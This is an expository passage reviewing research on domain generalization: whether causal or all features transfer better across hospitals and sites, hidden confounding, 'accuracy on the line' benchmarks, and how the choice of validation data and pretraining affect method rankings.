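Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features were among the least stable. Concept shift, here a change in the relation between a feature and the label, was large for race and place of birth in the income task, and for age in predicting public health insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were wrongly classed or that there were hidden confounders.

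Nastl and Hardt tested for some errors of this kind. Removing any one causal feature, or adding any one feature to the arguably causal group, did not change their conclusion. They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. These tests are more reassuring about single mistakes than about several at once, since the 23 features in the income task have more than eight million subsets.

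A third explanation is that the causal effects themselves differ between sites. Discrimination may affect incomes more in one region than in another. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. The one exception to their main result may have a similar explanation. When they predicted whether pupils at new schools would solve a problem, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy, although the skill clearly affects the answer. Schools may differ in which skills they teach well, which would be a Z → Y link with a changing P(Y | Z).

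Machlanski and colleagues support their objection with a simulation in which

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise.

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones, and train with s = 1. A model with all the features predicts better if s stays at 1, but a model with only x predicts better if s becomes −1. With a single r that is independent of x and has variance 1, the extra squared error is (1 − s)²b² for the first model and s²b² for the second. Using r therefore lowers the error as long as s is above one half, so the association can lose almost half its strength before it is better to drop r.

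The equation uses r to generate y, so r is really a cause with an unstable effect. The simulation shows that unstable features are dangerous, whether or not they are causes. The two sides largely agree on the size of the shift. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features do better only after a strong shift. They don't dispute the theory that causal predictors have the best worst case when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, but they doubt that real tabular data satisfy its assumptions.

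They also give a simple reason why ordinary training might succeed. They argue that if every site is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier at one site is the best at all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label, but it is false in general. In the worked example, reversing the link only reweights the four groups of patients, by factors of 9 and 1/9, but the scanner rule's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

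### The argument from hidden confounding

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes both findings to hidden variables that affect the features and the label, and whose distribution differs between sites. Neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) is then stable across sites, so methods that rely on either being stable are no longer justified.

In one simulation, Y rises with X within each site, but sites with a higher average X have a lower average Y because of a hidden variable U. A regression on the pooled data wrongly gives a negative slope, as do IRM, VREx and group DRO. Adding summary statistics of X for each site, such as its mean and quantiles, corrects the sign because the site's mean reflects U. Adding a feature that U influences also helps.

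The theory uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If φ is the model's representation and Ŷ its prediction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − ½ I(φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is how much the representation reveals about the label within a site. The last is the information that the prediction fails to use. The four terms in between measure differences between sites. Their main theorem is that if U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, these four terms cancel:

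I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

On this account, a model should learn the relationships within each site instead of looking for one that holds everywhere.

The first formula is an identity, but the cancellation can't hold in general. Suppose 90% of patients with portable scans are ill at one hospital and 10% at another. For fixed scans, the rates are 10% and 90%, and each hospital uses each type of scan for half its patients. Differences in frailty and triage, represented together by U, can produce this pattern. Scanner type carries no information about illness in the pooled data, but it carries 0.53 bits within each hospital. For a representation that contains only scanner type, the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 0.53. The formula also describes an average over a given set of sites, so at a new hospital the model would still have to infer which relationship between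 scanner type and illness applies.

The argument for informative non-causal features is easier to defend. In the earlier example, unrecorded heart failure made a hazy patch less reliable evidence of pneumonia at one hospital. Suppose the records include prescriptions for diuretics, which doctors give for heart failure. These drugs don't cause pneumonia, but a model could use the prescriptions to give the patch less weight when heart failure is likely, so the probability of pneumonia given all the features would differ less between hospitals. In simulated data with a known hidden confounder, Reddy and colleagues found that adding proxies for it reduced both prediction error and concept shift.

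The experiments on real data used eight of the 16 tasks, with the same groups of features. The table shows average accuracy at the new sites. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
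| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain comes from adding features that may well be causes. Adding the remaining features improved XGBoost by only 0.3 points and slightly hurt three of the other methods. These results weakly support the claim that non-causal features help, and they suggest that the strictly causal group did worse mainly because it left out real causes.

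The low scores of IRM and VREx also need some caution, because they are averages over five random settings and a penalty method can do very badly with an unsuitable weight. But Nastl and Hardt tuned their methods and still found no advantage for IRM. In slides for the conference version of *When Shifts Happen*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues again report a higher score for the ordinary network (80.9%) than for group DRO (79.6%) or IRM (65.5%).

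To show that hidden confounding is common, Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in the eight data sets and found all four in every one. However, their estimates of concept shift, I(Y; E | X), are around 2 in seven of them, and the true value can't exceed 1 bit because the labels are binary. Their other three estimates imply values between about 0.02 and 0.42. Even finding all four shifts would not prove hidden confounding, because differences in a mechanism, such as states' eligibility rules for food stamps, can produce the same pattern.

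The type of link helps explain why using all the features worked so well. High blood pressure helps predict diabetes largely because of biology, which may be similar across the groups that served as sites. This is a Y → Z link with a fairly stable P(Z | Y). Age, as a cause of diabetes, can be useful in the same way. Even an association produced by a hidden common cause is worth using if that cause is about as common at the new site. A link created by a scanner policy is less reliable because a hospital can quickly reverse the policy.

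### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

Across many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy at the training sites also have higher accuracy at new ones. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and some take it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined showed accuracy on the line, including many from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

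The worked example shows how this happens. Suppose each model uses the scanner rule for a share w of patients and the sign rule for the rest, and w varies between models. A model's accuracy at the training site is then 0.8 + 0.1w. At a new site, half the patients have portable scans, and the share who are ill is q among these patients and 1 − q among the others. The model's accuracy there is 0.8 + (q − 0.8)w.

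| Ill, if portable, at the new site (q) | Change in accuracy there for each point gained at the training site |
|---|---|
| 90% (unchanged) | +1 |
| 85% | +0.5 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 50% | −3 |
| 10% (reversed) | −7 |

At 85%, the link is weaker, but the models that rely on it most still do best. A benchmark with such a shift would favour ordinary training even if the link were entirely spurious. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. (2024) therefore look for data sets in which the non-causal association reverses or becomes much weaker.

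Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test of a benchmark, though. If every model used the scanner for 30% of patients and differed only in how well it recognised the patch, models that were more accurate at one site would also be more accurate at the other, even after the link had reversed. Yet each model would still lose 24 points. The test can also err in the opposite direction, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

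Averages can also hide the failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, which searches a test set for cases on which models with higher training-site accuracy do worse. These cases sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Such a search could find some of them by chance, but the groups were coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. For example, MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest.

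*NICO++* (2023) favours almost the opposite kind of benchmark, with large changes in P(X) and only limited changes in P(Y | X). The two positions are compatible when the image determines the label. Moving a waterbird onto land breaks the association with the background, but the photograph still shows a waterbird, so P(Y | X) stays the same. In coloured MNIST, the digit's shape does not fully determine the label, so colour adds information, and reversing its link to the label changes P(Y | X).

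It is fair to call the common benchmarks "misspecified" as tests of resistance to shortcuts, but less fair if they are meant to predict performance at a typical new site, where many associations may persist. Choosing only data sets on which shortcuts fail would make ordinary training look worse than it is in practice. Neither type of benchmark measures how often links reverse in deployment, which we would need to know to decide which type is more realistic.

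### Constructed reversals and real hospitals

Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds are useful for diagnosing a method because their makers know which feature is the shortcut. For coloured MNIST, they also know the best possible accuracy without it. But researchers chose how much the link between the shortcut and the label reverses, so while these tests can show that a method works when such a link breaks, they can't show that one is likely to break in hospital data.

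Data from real sites contain realistic shifts, but they make it harder to tell why a method succeeds or fails. Nastl and Hardt defined many of the sites in their medical tasks by patient characteristics instead of by hospital, using race for diabetes, body mass index for high blood pressure and insurance for hospital deaths. Such tests show whether a model works for different groups of people, but provide little evidence about how it handles new scanners or record systems.

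Data from many hospitals may not expose a misleading pattern if the hospitals all follow the same policy. Nastl and Hardt describe a project that used data from 78 American hospitals to predict deaths from pneumonia, in order to find patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of death because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict well at any other hospital with that policy, but could be dangerous if it led doctors to send asthma patients home.

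A change over time can provide a better test. In another study, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, performance fell sharply for models trained on the raw data but stayed much steadier for models trained on data in which experts had grouped different measurements of the same quantity. This supports correcting for how hospitals record data, though it doesn't show that the grouped measurements were causes.

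Ignoring a process because it varies between domains can also do harm. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the timing and choice of tests carry information about severity, but these habits differ between weekdays and weekends. A common precaution is to discard this information. When trained on weekday admissions and tested on weekend ones, models that discarded it transferred worse than a network that learned to predict when tests were done and which were missing, alongside survival. Doctors' habits evidently stayed similar enough to be useful. Both groups came from the same database, so transfer to a different hospital might be harder.

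Researchers can also change the mix of patients in real data without adding an artificial shortcut. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, studied 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. They compared random groups of patients with groups selected for extreme values of the label or the model's score, which had a different mix of cancer types. The comparison revealed models whose predictions depended on cancer type, which the AUC had not shown. A shortcut can therefore keep working across groups of patients with a similar composition.

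These results fit the earlier hospital comparison, in which the pneumonia model failed in Indiana only when prevalence had differed between the training hospitals. So whether a causal method helps depends more on what changed between the hospitals than on whether the data are real.

### How the choice of validation data affects the ranking

Every penalty method has settings, and the choice of settings can decide the result. DomainBed includes three procedures for choosing them, which use held-out data from the training sites, each training site left out in turn, or data from the test site itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without such a procedure.

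Models that use the shortcut score better on held-out data from the training sites, as the worked example showed, so choosing settings on that data would select the weakest penalty available. The "causal" method then becomes almost the same as ordinary training. Nastl and Hardt chose settings this way, which may have understated what the methods could do, but it can't explain why causal methods did *worse* than ordinary training with all the features.

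Leaving out one training site for validation helps only if the training sites differ enough. In coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does at both training sites, so validation favours a model that uses colour whichever site is left out. That model then fails when the link between colour and label reverses. An alternative is to choose the model by checking for the independence that the method is meant to achieve. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), this worked better than choosing by validation accuracy, but it requires knowing which independence to check for.

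Choosing settings on labelled data from the test site avoids these problems, but a hospital with such labels could also use them to estimate prevalence or retrain the model. Comparisons are fair only if every method can use the same information. CoPA had test-site labels that its competitors lacked, TTLSA had unlabelled test inputs, and CACM had the recorded colour of each training image. Their results therefore reflect both the methods and this extra information.

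Pretraining can leak information about the test site too. Most image models start from a network pretrained on a very large collection, which may contain pictures similar to those at the "unseen" site. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, question whether recent gains come from better methods or from better pretrained networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several sites and starting from networks pretrained without labels, to reduce the leak. A network pretrained on millions of sketches and paintings may need no special method to recognise a dog in a new style, but that gives little reason to expect it to do as well on images from a new scanner that were not in the collection.
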